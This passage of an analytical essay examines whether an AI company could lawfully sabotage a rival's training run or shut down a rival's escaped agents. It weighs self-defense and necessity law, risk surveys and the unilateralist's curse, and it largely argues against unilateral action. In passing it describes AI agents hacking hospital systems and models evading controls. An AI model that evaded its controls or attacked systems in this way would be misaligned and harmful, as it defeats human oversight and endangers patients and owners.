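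Roeder's fallback argument was that the killing was manslaughter instead of murder. Kansas treats an intentional killing as manslaughter if the killer honestly but unreasonably believed in circumstances that would have justified deadly force. The court held that this rule helps only a defendant who would have been justified if his belief had been true. Roeder correctly believed that Tiller would perform abortions the next day, but that did not justify killing him. The court compared Roeder to an opponent of the death penalty who kills a prison warden to prevent executions.

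Kansas has since rewritten its statutes on the use of force, but the version that the Kansas Court of Appeals quoted in *State v. Uk* still requires an "imminent use of unlawful force".

### How far the comparison goes

A company's disabling a rival's machines would be far closer to Tilson's trespass than to murdering a doctor. Tilson injured nobody and still had no defense. Like her, the company would be stopping others from doing something lawful because it believed innocent people would otherwise die.

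But Tilson and the clinic agreed about what happens in an abortion and disagreed about whether the law should treat it as the killing of a person. The company that intervenes and its rival, by contrast, disagree only about what a machine will do. A court could not dismiss the company's fear as a private moral belief, because if the fear is correct, every legal system recognizes the harm.

For the same reason, the company has a stronger case than Roeder under the Kansas court's test for mistaken beliefs. Even if Roeder's beliefs about the next day had been true, Tiller would have been doing his lawful job, whereas if the company is right about the planned run, a machine will kill people who never consented.

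Opponents of nuclear power are more like the company, because both disagreed with the authorities about whether a technology was safe. Protesters at the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas claimed a related defense called compulsion. The Kansas Supreme Court recounted in Tilson's case that a state appeals court had refused to let the jury consider this defense, because it did not apply to stopping acts that the legislature had expressly decided were not criminal. So a defendant can lose even when the dispute is about physical danger.

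However, the Kansas legislature had made a decision about nuclear power, while the planned run is lawful mainly because nobody has prohibited it. That difference may persuade a court to consider a necessity defense, but it does not make the rival's lawful work unlawful force.

Permission for an activity also does not make every result lawful. A pedestrian may defend herself against a licensed driver who steers at her. In the ongoing-attack case, the rival's permission to build its agents does not matter, because nobody allowed them to break into a hospital's computers. In the planned-run case, the rival is doing only what the law allows.

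To treat a rival as an aggressor because it broke an AI regulation, the company would need to show that the rival violated a rule against the danger itself, such as a ban on running the system without certain controls. A California developer that fails to publish the safety plan required by SB 53 has broken the law, but that does not make its training run an attack on the public, just as a truck driver's failure to keep a log book is not an attack on other drivers.

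Another Kansas case counts against the company in the all-rivals case. A man who trespassed at Tiller's clinic claimed to be preventing illegal abortions, but according to the opinion in *Roeder*, an appeals court found that his main purpose was to prevent all abortions, legal or not. A company that disabled every leading project could hardly claim that it was acting only against the illegal ones.

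### A neighbour who endangers everyone

Many people think the law is wrong to treat a dangerous training run as the developer's own business. Nate Soares, a researcher who believes advanced AI may well kill everyone, defended a version of this view in 2023. He addressed his argument to libertarians, who generally want people to be free to do as they like unless they violate someone else's rights.

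Soares starts with a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust and endangers your child. You could hire mercenaries to close the factory, but he could hire them too. A common libertarian solution is to make him pay for the damage. If the damage is large enough, he will then find a cleaner way to work or stop.

Paying afterwards works only if the person responsible can afford it. If he takes a risk that could cost more than he owns, he keeps any profit, but other people bear the losses he can't cover. Soares calls this theft with extra steps. He thinks that people who impose such risks should have to carry insurance, and that AI developers are taking the largest such risk. Ordinary insurance would be useless against human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect. He therefore proposes "apocalypse insurance", which would pay everyone in advance for the risk to their lives.

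One reader estimated the premium using a forecast of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and valuing the world at twenty times its annual economic output. Spread over 77 years, the premium came to about $100 billion a year. With the acting company's figure of 10%, the same method gives about $2.6 trillion a year, which no developer could pay. Soares would welcome that result, because he wants premiums to make reckless projects unaffordable.

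Soares's argument makes it plausible that the rival wrongs people by endangering them without their consent, but it doesn't follow that a competitor may break the rival's machines. Soares does not expect anyone to adopt his insurance scheme, and he wants states to shut down AI development together. The competitor would also owe premiums for its own training runs, and if it couldn't pay them, it would be stealing from the public in the same way.

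Another reader did defend force. If your neighbour stacks dynamite on his own land, right beside your house, and says he just likes how it looks, you surely don't have to wait until he lights the fuse. The reader thought the same could be true of a home-made nuclear reactor whose builder means no harm, if a reasonable person would be confident that it was very likely to hurt someone badly. But he advised taking the evidence to third parties first, and he expected an attack on an AI laboratory to backfire. By his standard, the planned run is a weak case for force, since even the acting company thinks it will probably hurt nobody.

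### Vague and future threats

A third reader doubted that strict libertarians could accept Soares's argument. He quoted Murray Rothbard, an American economist and a founder of modern libertarianism, who held that people may use force only against aggression or a direct threat of it. The threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and the aggressor must have shown it by some overt act. Rothbard warned that if people could also use force against "vague and future" threats, they could excuse any tyranny.

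Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, accepts that Rothbard's rule does not allow force against some risks. He thinks that flying a plane over someone's house does not violate that person's rights, even though the plane might crash, and that the risks of nuclear power are legitimate too. Rothbard's rule resembles Kimberly Ferzan's requirement of an attack and shares its advantage of not letting both sides strike first. The rule clearly does not allow force against the planned run.

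But the rule is hard to accept for large risks. If a man loads one of a revolver's ten chambers, spins the cylinder and points the gun at a stranger, he will probably not kill her. Anyone nearby may still knock the gun out of his hand without waiting to see whether the chamber is loaded. So a 10% risk of death can be aggression. The reader who quoted Rothbard similarly regarded the exclusion of AI risk as a fault in the theory.

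Unlike the rival, the man with the revolver has picked out a victim and gets nothing from the game that could justify the risk, and anyone who looks into the cylinder can confirm the odds. The rival hopes to build something useful and thinks the chance of disaster may be one in a million. Much of the dispute about aggression is about evidence, because if the company's 10% estimate were as easy to check as the number of bullets, it would be natural to call the rival an aggressor once the run began.

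### Reckless endangerment

American criminal law already punishes some people merely for creating a risk. Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits a misdemeanor if he recklessly does something that places or may place someone else in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. The code presumes both recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if he thinks it isn't loaded.

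If the planned run were reckless endangerment, the company could answer the objection that its rival was doing nothing illegal. But recklessness requires consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave. A rival that sincerely puts the chance of disaster at one in a million is not consciously disregarding a 10% risk, so even if its estimate is badly wrong, it is at most negligent.

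The rival's documents could change this. If its safety team had estimated the chance at 10% and its managers had gone ahead without further precautions, a prosecutor would have a serious case. Sam Altman's remark about "lights out for all of us", which Wynd Kaufmyn cited to explain her blockade, would be much weaker evidence. It shows that a developer knows AI could be catastrophic, but not that a particular run carries a substantial risk.

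The risk must also be unjustifiable. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patients would otherwise die. The rival would point to the diseases its system might cure and the precautions it had taken. The company would answer that the surgeon's patients agreed to the operation, but the world's eight billion people have not agreed to the run. This is a strong reply, but no court has had to decide how large a benefit could justify a small chance of killing everyone.

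Even a clear case of reckless endangerment might not count as unlawful force. A man who drives through a village at twice the speed limit endangers people and may well be guilty of that crime. A villager may pull a child out of his path, and perhaps put a barrier across the road if there is no time to call the police. But she may not slash his tyres a month earlier because she has heard he plans to speed. In the planned-run case, any crime of endangerment would ordinarily begin when the run did, or later if the unfinished system could not yet hurt anyone.

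### Threats without fault

The rival's staff may mean well and take every precaution they know of. Philosophers have long disputed whether such people can lose their right not to be harmed, and they usually discuss the question through cases of killing. In an example from Robert Nozick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in its entry on self-defense, someone has thrown an innocent woman down a well and you are trapped at the bottom. Her falling body will kill you, but you will cushion her fall and she will survive. You could save yourself by vaporizing her with a ray gun.

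Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, argued that you may kill the falling woman because she will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, even though she can't help it. On this view, people lose their protection against being killed because of what they are about to do to someone, whether or not they are to blame.

In *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, Michael Otsuka (2013) restates the view he had defended since 1994 that someone who is not morally responsible for being a threat is not liable to defensive killing. The falling woman can no more control where she lands than a stone can. Otsuka thinks that if you may not kill a bystander to save yourself, you may not kill her either. Jeff McMahan (2018) describes the same argument and adds that killing such a person can't normally be justified as the lesser evil, since one innocent person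 would die in either case.

Someone can be responsible for a threat without being to blame for it. In McMahan's best-known example, a careful driver keeps his car in good condition, but a freak accident sends it towards a pedestrian. She can save herself only by blowing up the car with him inside. He has done nothing wrong, but he chose to drive, knowing that cars occasionally go out of control. McMahan thinks this makes him responsible for the threat and therefore liable, unlike the falling woman, who made no such choice.

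On a stricter view, only a culpable person is liable to defensive force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the driver would not be liable on this view, because he acted permissibly on his evidence, and that many people find this too hard on the pedestrian. The Model Penal Code is closer to Thomson's view. Its definition of unlawful force includes force that would be a tort if the person using it had been negligent, so the driver's lack of fault does not by itself prevent the pedestrian from defending herself.

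One can object that McMahan is too hard on drivers. Nearly everyone benefits from careful driving and shares its risks, so it seems unfair to single out the unlucky driver. This defense of drivers is less convincing when applied to AI developers. Everyone may benefit from their systems, but a few companies decide how much risk to take and keep much of the profit, and most people have had no say.

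For both Thomson and McMahan, liability depends on whether a person actually threatens someone's rights. By the company's own estimate, there is a 90% chance that the planned run threatens nobody. If it threatens nobody, then nobody at the rival is liable to anything, and a company that breaks the machines wrongs their owner. The company could reply that exposing people to a 10% risk of death violates their rights even if nothing happens. Without that reply, it must admit that it is probably about to attack people who have kept all their rights.

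### Owners, engineers, customers and machines

Even if the run is dangerous, the people connected with the rival played very different parts in it. The founders and directors chose to start the run after hearing the warnings, and they expect to profit from it. On McMahan's view, they are responsible for the danger even if they were careful, and also culpable if they were careless. They also meet Otsuka's requirement of responsibility. Thomson would ask only whether they are about to violate people's rights. It is therefore fairly easy to argue that they are liable to lose some machines. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns a few of the rival's shares made no such choice, but she would bear part of the loss.

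The engineers are responsible too, because they know what they are building and could work elsewhere. But each contributes only a little, and McMahan thinks that how much harm a person is liable to depends partly on how culpable he is and how likely the threat is to come about. An engineer may be liable to lose months of work, which is very different from being liable to injury. Some of the engineers may also be making the run safer, and it would be odd to count a woman who designs the emergency shutdown as an aggressor because the company employs her.

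The rival's customers threaten nobody. Their subscriptions help pay for the next training run, but someone who buys a car has not attacked the people whom the manufacturer's next model may injure. On all three views the customers are bystanders, and Thomson's permission to kill an innocent threat does not extend to bystanders. If a clinic depends on the rival's model to read its scans, the company needs a separate justification for cutting off its access. That justification can only be necessity, and the company may have to compensate the clinic.

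An AI system is the hardest possible aggressor to classify, but disabling it is the easiest to justify. The model code's section on self-defense does not cover an AI system because it is not a person. But *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) argues that American law already lets people defend themselves against animals and objects, and that a robot is another object. Because a robot has no right to protect itself, a person may destroy it in response to a threat that would not justify killing a human being.

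Zhu and colleagues wrote about delivery and security robots that come close to people on the pavement. Their reasoning about proportionality should also apply to escaped agents, though someone who shuts down agents on a distant server is less obviously acting in self-defense. A court might prefer to treat the shutdown as a case of necessity, as it might if someone shot a dog attacking a stranger.

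If an AI system had moral rights, the philosophers' dispute would matter much more. Thomson would still let people destroy a system that was about to kill them. Otsuka would treat the system like the falling woman if it was not morally responsible for the threat. Even then, destroying one system to save many people might be the lesser evil. If the system has no rights, only the rights of its owner and users are at stake.

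In the ongoing-attack case, the rival resembles the careful driver whose car has gone out of control. OpenAI was in roughly this position when its agents broke into Hugging Face, although a developer that had missed several warning signs would be less innocent than that driver. On McMahan's view, a developer that releases agents is responsible for what they do even if it took precautions, so it can't complain much if a rescuer damages its servers to save patients. In the planned-run case, the rival has not yet started the run that could cause harm.

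### When the defender helped to cause the danger

If running a dangerous project makes a developer liable, the company that would halt the project is probably liable too. It also trains advanced AI, and its progress gives competitors a reason to hurry.

Suppose five developers each plan one run with a 10% chance of producing an unstoppable system, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them produces such a system is:

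1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If the acting company disables one rival's run, four runs remain and the chance falls to 34%. But one of the five runs is the company's own, and cancelling it would achieve the same reduction legally and without wronging anyone. A company that has not done this will have difficulty arguing that it had no lawful way to reduce the danger.

The company may answer that its own run is much safer, with a risk of perhaps 1%. If that is true, cancelling the rival's run would do far more good than cancelling its own. However, the rival probably says the same about its own work. The company may also say that if it stopped, only reckless developers would remain in the lead. This is a reason to stay in the race, and perhaps a good one, but its competitors give the same reason.

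Criminal law has rules for people who create the danger from which they later defend someone. Under section 3.04(2) of the Model Penal Code, a person may not use deadly force if he provoked the attack in the same encounter in order to cause death or serious injury. This rule would hardly affect the acting company, because it didn't enter the race to build AI in order to provoke an attack and kill someone, and it wants to break machines, not use deadly force.

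Other rules on provocation are broader, but a person can often regain the right to defend himself by backing off. Zhu and colleagues describe *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked a man and stepped back, and the man then came at him with a knife. The court held that stepping back had revived Rowe's right to defend himself. An AI developer could step back by halting its own dangerous training before acting against a competitor's. That wouldn't give it a defense by itself, but the developer would be much harder to accuse of using safety as a pretext.

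Section 3.02(2) of the code is a much greater threat to the company. It limits the necessity defense for anyone who carelessly helped to cause the emergency. The limit applies to crimes for which recklessness is enough to convict, and these include criminal mischief, which under section 220.3 covers recklessly damaging someone else's property. So a company that had recklessly helped to create the danger would lose the defense to the most obvious charge against it. It could still plead necessity to burglary, which requires entering a building with the purpose of committing a crime there. California's rule on contributing to the emergency is harsher because it removes the defense altogether.

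A prosecutor would have to show that the company had been reckless, and might use the company's own evidence. To prove that the rival's planned training run is an emergency, the company's engineers would testify that training such systems could kill everyone. The prosecutor would then ask when they had first believed this, and why they had gone on training such systems themselves. The earlier and more forceful the company's warnings, the better the evidence that it knew about the risk. Its best answer would be that its risk was justified because it had been more careful than others and had joined a race that was already under way. A jury might accept that answer, but it would then have to consider whether the rival's risk was justified for the same reasons.

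There is a good argument that these rules are too harsh on rescuers. Suppose a camper carelessly lets his fire spread towards a village, and he can stop it by tearing down a farmer's fence. If the law will punish him for destroying the fence because he started the fire, he has a reason to run away. The villagers did nothing to cause the fire, and their safety shouldn't depend on the past conduct of the only person who can help them. It would be better to excuse him for destroying the fence and punish him for his carelessness with the fire.

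This argument is convincing in the ongoing-attack case. If patients are in danger now and the company can save them, it hardly matters that the company once published a method that the rival used to build its agents. A court can settle the company's share of the blame afterwards. The argument is less convincing in the planned-run case, where the company has a month, is still running its own dangerous project, and proposes to stop the rival's first.

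Disabling all rivals is even harder to justify, because the company would stop everyone who contributes to the danger except itself. It would have to show that building advanced AI makes every other developer an aggressor while it keeps its own right to build. It could distinguish itself only by claiming that its work is safer, and after disabling its rivals it would be the only leading developer left to judge that claim.

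## Whether the company's belief is reasonable

The acting company could be wrong about its rival. The planned run might be harmless, or what looks like an attack on a hospital might be something else. The law often protects a defender who makes a mistake, but legal systems differ on how good her reasons must be.

### The subway shooting

On December 22, 1984, four youths were riding a New York subway train when one or two of them walked up to Bernhard Goetz and asked for five dollars. None of them showed a weapon. Goetz, who had been injured in an earlier mugging, pulled out an unlicensed pistol and shot all four, paralyzing one of them, Darryl Cabey. He told the police he knew from a smile that they wanted to "play with me", and that he feared they would maim him.

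In *People v Goetz*, the prosecutor told a grand jury to consider whether Goetz had behaved as a reasonable man would have in his situation. Two lower courts dismissed the most serious charges because they thought only Goetz's own beliefs mattered. New York's highest court reinstated the charges. Chief Judge Wachtler (1986) wrote for the court that if an honest belief were enough, citizens could "set their own standards for the permissible use of force".

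A New York jury therefore decides first whether the defendant really believed that force was necessary, and then whether a reasonable person in his circumstances could have believed it. New York appeal courts still apply both parts of the test, as in *People v Damanski*. The circumstances include what the defendant knew about the people facing him and any experience that gave him good grounds for fear. This would help the acting company, because its engineers know more about AI than most people do. But a belief based on "mere fear or fancy or remote hearsay information" has not been enough in New York for over a century.

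An objective test doesn't guarantee a conviction. In 1987 a jury acquitted Goetz of attempted murder and assault and convicted him only of a gun offense. Nine years later a civil jury ordered him to pay Cabey $43 million.

### An honest mistake in Jamaica

English law is more lenient toward people who make mistakes. The leading case concerns Solomon Beckford, a Jamaican police officer. According to his account, as summarized in e-lawresources' *Beckford v The Queen*, the police had received a report that a man was terrorizing his mother with a gun. Beckford said the man ran from the house and fired at the police, so he shot him dead, but nobody ever found a gun.

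The trial judge told the jury that Beckford's belief had to be reasonable. In 1987 the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from Jamaica, decided that an honest belief was enough. Lord Griffiths reasoned in *Beckford v The Queen* that someone who genuinely believes the facts would justify self-defense does not intend to act unlawfully. He did not expect many false claims, because juries seldom accept that a defendant held a belief without reasonable grounds.

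Griffiths followed a 1983 English case about the mistaken defense of a stranger. Gladstone Williams attacked a man who seemed to be assaulting another person. The man had said that he was a police officer making an arrest, but he did not show a warrant card. The Court of Appeal held that Williams could rely on a genuine mistake, even an unreasonable one.

The force must still be a reasonable response to the facts as the defendant saw them, and CPS guidance for prosecutors says that an act is not reasonable merely because someone considered it necessary. An English jury could accept that the company sincerely believed there was a 10% chance of catastrophe and still decide that breaking a rival's machines was an unreasonable response.

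### A hospital testing its own defenses

Suppose the acting company sees the rival's agents breaking into a hospital's computers and shuts down the agents' servers. It then learns that the hospital had hired the rival to test its security. Like Williams, the company has stopped something that looked like an attack but was lawful.

If English law treats the damage as force, the company has a good chance of being acquitted of damaging the servers. A New York jury would ask whether a reasonable developer would have called the hospital first. It might excuse the company for not calling if a patient's ventilator seemed about to fail, but not if the agents appeared to be reading billing records.

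The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code takes a middle course by letting prosecutors charge an honest but careless defender with crimes of recklessness or negligence. Hawaii copied the rule, and Justia's *2023 Hawaii Revised Statutes* (2023) also covers a defender who is careless in "failing to acquire" knowledge that would have mattered. A company that realized the hospital might be running a test but did not call would be reckless, while one that never thought of the possibility would be negligent at most.

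This difference could decide the case, because ordinary negligence usually isn't enough for the crime of damaging property. Hawaii's legislature later required beliefs to be reasonable as well, and its official commentary concludes that a negligent defender now apparently loses the defense entirely. New York rejected the Institute's compromise from the start and gives a defender either a complete defense or none.

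English civil courts are stricter about mistaken beliefs than English criminal courts. In 1998 a police officer raiding a flat in Sussex shot dead a naked man named James Ashley. A criminal court acquitted the officer, and Ashley's family sued. According to 5RB, a set of barristers' chambers, the House of Lords held in 2008 that a mistaken belief is a defense to a civil claim only if the defendant proves it was reasonable. The rival could therefore recover the cost of its servers from a company that an English jury had acquitted.

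The civil standard may matter in an American criminal trial too, since the privilege to damage property to avert a public disaster requires a reasonable belief. A company whose belief was honest but unreasonable would get little help from the privilege.

### Three things to believe

The company must reasonably believe that the threat exists, that disabling the project would stop it, and that no milder step would. Wachtler separated the belief that triggers a right to use force from the belief that force is necessary. A defendant can have good reasons for one belief but not the other, and Wynd Kaufmyn's jurors may have decided that this was true of her.

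Each belief adds a chance of being wrong. Suppose the company puts the danger from the planned run at 10%. It also thinks there is a 50% chance that disabling the project would prevent the catastrophe, and a 50% chance that milder steps would fail. If these chances are independent, the probability that its act is both effective and necessary is:

10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5%

The last two figures are invented. The company would have to defend figures of its own, and even a careful estimate of the danger would give it only the first.

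The first belief is also a problem under New York's statute, which protects someone who reasonably believes that another person is using unlawful force or is about to. A company that puts the danger at 10% believes that the run probably won't hurt anyone. Even if every expert agreed with that estimate, the company would not hold the belief the statute requires.

Necessity is more flexible, but the company would still have to persuade the jury that a reasonable person could estimate the risk at about 10% and would see it as a reason to damage someone else's property. AI experts can help with the estimate, but they have no special authority on when damaging property is reasonable.

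### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group collected the answers in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

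One question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The acting company would certainly quote these figures, because the median matches its own estimate of 10%. But the researchers were estimating the risk from all future AI, not from one training run. If a total risk of 10% came equally from a hundred independent runs, each run would carry a risk of about 0.1%, a hundredth of the company's figure. The question the researchers answered also covered outcomes in which people are disempowered but survive.

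Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, drew a similar distinction between AI in general and particular systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that he put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade above 10%. But he also said that "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A company could agree with him on both points and still have no grounds for stopping the rival's next run.

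Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about a shorter period. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. The experts thought 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual.

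The highest figure among the study's most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, designing weapons and spreading copies of themselves. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilization-wide harm to something like democracy. A very expensive accident that killed nobody would count, so a company can't use 21.5% as the chance that everyone dies. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures are expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

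The experts gave a 16.6% chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers. The company and a rival that was hurrying could each cite this figure against the other.

Estimates of the risk vary greatly with who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on the subject at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began. Researchers in the 2023 survey, who were asked a slightly different question, averaged 16.2%, with individual answers from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That study also put the 2023 survey's question to 241 AI models. The company could ask its own model too, but models learn from what people write, so their answers are not independent evidence.

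*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that different framings of a question can produce substantially different answers. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of the extinction question in 2023 got similar responses, with a median of 5% on most and 10% on one. The fear of extinction is therefore hard to dismiss as the product of one badly worded question.

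Jurors will also have their own views about the risk. In September 2026 the polling firm Public First surveyed more than two thousand people in each of six countries, including Britain, Germany and the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and that 12% on average thought it almost certain. Between 22% and 33% saw very little risk or none. A jury of twelve would probably include both people who see at least a moderate risk and people who see little or none.

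The surveys are good evidence that a reasonable person can worry about advanced AI, but they are weak evidence about any particular run and contain no evidence about whether disabling it would help.

### A warning that is usually false

The company would have a better case if a test had flagged this particular run as dangerous. Suppose 2% of training runs are catastrophic, and a warning test flags 90% of those but also 10% of the safe ones. The company somehow applies the test to the rival's planned run, and the test flags it.

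It is tempting to conclude that the run is 90% likely to be catastrophic. Among 1,000 runs, however, 20 would be catastrophic and 980 safe. The test would flag 18 of the catastrophic runs and 98 of the safe ones, so the chance that a flagged run is catastrophic is:

18 ÷ (18 + 98) = 15.5%

After a failed test, a run is nearly eight times as likely to be dangerous as it was before, which is a very good reason to look more closely. But about 85% of the runs that fail the test are still harmless.

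The answer depends heavily on how common catastrophic runs were to begin with, and this is what the company and its rival disagree about.

| Chance of catastrophe before the test | Chance after the test flags the run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 15.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| One in a million | About nine in a million |

If the company starts at 10% and the rival at one in a million, they can accept the same test result, do the arithmetic correctly and still reach very different conclusions. No run has yet produced a system that nobody could stop, so nobody can settle the starting figure by counting past cases or measure how often the test would catch such a system. Researchers can try the test on substitutes, such as models deliberately trained to misbehave, but a really dangerous system might behave differently.

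Whether it is reasonable to act on a warning that is usually false depends on how much harm the action would do. Most fire alarms are false, but people are right to leave the building because they lose only a few minutes. They would be wrong to flood a neighbour's flat every time his alarm rang. A 15.5% chance of catastrophe is ample reason to ask the rival for a delay and test again. If a second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first, a run that failed both would be catastrophic about 62% of the time.

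### Ten companies, each judging alone

Under the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Later judges added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis. The acting company might argue by analogy that its fear is reasonable because many serious researchers share it.

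That seems right about the fear. But a doctor who follows one school of thought has a patient who came to him for help, whereas the rival belongs to the opposing school and has not agreed to anything. The rival could also use the analogy to defend its own optimism. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than it does now, and another 34% if it developed more slowly.

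Wachtler wanted to prevent someone with "aberrational or bizarre" thoughts from deciding for himself when to use force. A reasonableness test does this fairly well, but it does much less to restrain the most frightened member of a field in which sensible people disagree.

Suppose ten companies are each able to disable a certain project, which is in fact safe. Each examines it carefully, but has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must be stopped. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts wrongly is:

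1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Each company is right 95% of the time, which most people would call reasonable, but the project still has a 40% chance of suffering an unjustified attack.

In a 2016 article, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people want to do what is best for everyone, each can act without the others, and each may misjudge the effects. The decision then falls to whoever is most in favor of acting. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

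The three philosophers suggested several remedies, all of which require a person to give less weight to her own judgment. People can pool their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can reason that her decision will only make a difference if she is more convinced than everyone else, which suggests she may have made a mistake. Similarly, a sensible bidder at an auction for an oil field lowers her offer because whoever bids most has probably overestimated the oil. The group can also agree to follow a vote, or to leave the decision to one person or institution.

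Requiring even two of the ten companies to reach the same conclusion independently would cut the chance of a wrongful attack from 40% to about 9%. Requiring six to do so would cut it to about three in a million.

Real companies would be less independent than this. They read the same papers, hire one another's staff and use similar tests, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance of a wrongful attack would be only 5%, but their agreement would not provide a check on their judgment.

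The company can reply, with good reason, that the curse affects its rival too. Ten developers may each consider whether a certain kind of run is safe enough to start. If a single run is enough to endanger everyone, the most optimistic developer effectively decides for all of them, and an estimate of one in a million may reflect which developers are still in the race more than the actual danger. This is a strong argument against letting any developer decide alone to start such a run, but it doesn't support letting another developer decide alone to stop it, because both problems need collective remedies.

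### Evidence from a competitor

The acting company also has a commercial motive to believe the worst about its rival. This can bias even honest executives, because people scrutinize welcome conclusions less carefully than unwelcome ones.

A judge raised something like this worry in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started his own AI company, accused his former partners of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. His lawyers planned to call Stuart Russell as an expert witness and wanted him to tell the jury that AI could cause human extinction.

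On April 30, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to allow testimony about human extinction from AI, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Musk's lawyer objected that the risk was real and recognized by experts around the world. She replied that the trial concerned a charitable trust, not the safety of AI, and that Russell could discuss only the risks she had found credible. She also remarked on Musk's own position in the industry, saying that plenty of people would not want to "put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

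Gonzalez Rogers's ruling would not keep such testimony out of the acting company's trial, where a central issue would be whether the company reasonably feared a catastrophe. She acknowledged that a federal court might one day hold a trial about whether AI had harmed humanity. But a judge could admit testimony about the danger and still exclude a precise estimate of its probability. Federal courts require expert testimony to come from reliable methods, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, has said of the risk that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In the same interview he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A court might well admit such a remark to show what the company had heard, without accepting the number as true.

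Some of the company's best evidence may be secret. It may have seen one of its own unreleased models evade controls, and may expect the rival's system to do the same. Under Wachtler's opinion, a defendant's private knowledge counts, so secret evidence could make the belief reasonable. But the company alone would have chosen which results to keep. If it ran twenty independent tests on a safe system, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 88%. A jury that saw only the alarm would be misled, and so might the company's own directors if their staff showed them only that result.

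Keeping the evidence secret also weakens the company's claim that nothing milder would work, because the obvious milder step is to show the evidence to the rival. If the company kept quiet to protect its trade secrets, it chose to break the rival's machines rather than reveal something about its own. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous, the company could still show it to a regulator in confidence.

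The company can answer that developers know the danger best. Outsiders see only finished products, and the AI Impacts survey probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less. People inside those companies are often more frightened than the survey's median respondent. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research released in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the sample was not representative, because Palisade approached people through its own contacts and interviewed many safety staff.

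These warnings deserve to be taken seriously because most of the people giving them are criticizing an industry that has paid them well, whereas the company taking action would be accusing a competitor. Even so, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

Insiders also know much more about their own systems than about a rival's. The company's engineers may understand how a model of this kind could escape, but they probably haven't seen the rival's safety tests, emergency controls or plans for stopping partway. So their expertise supports a general warning better than it supports a 10% estimate for the rival's run.

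Many of these insiders have also asked for government action. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could advance faster than anyone can understand or control. It describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The signatories agree with the acting company that the danger is serious, but they propose a collective remedy.

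### Would an independent assessor be enough?

The company could try to remove the suspicion of bias by asking someone else to judge the run. Prominent supporters of independent assessment of AI models include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for it in September 2026, according to a *Bloomberg* report on Insider.gr.

An assessor's finding could make the company's fear more reasonable, but only under certain conditions. The assessor would need access to the rival's system and safety measures, because an expert who sees only the company's evidence would probably share its mistakes. The company should not be free to consult one assessor after another until one agrees with it. It should also say beforehand that it will accept the result if the assessor finds the run safe.

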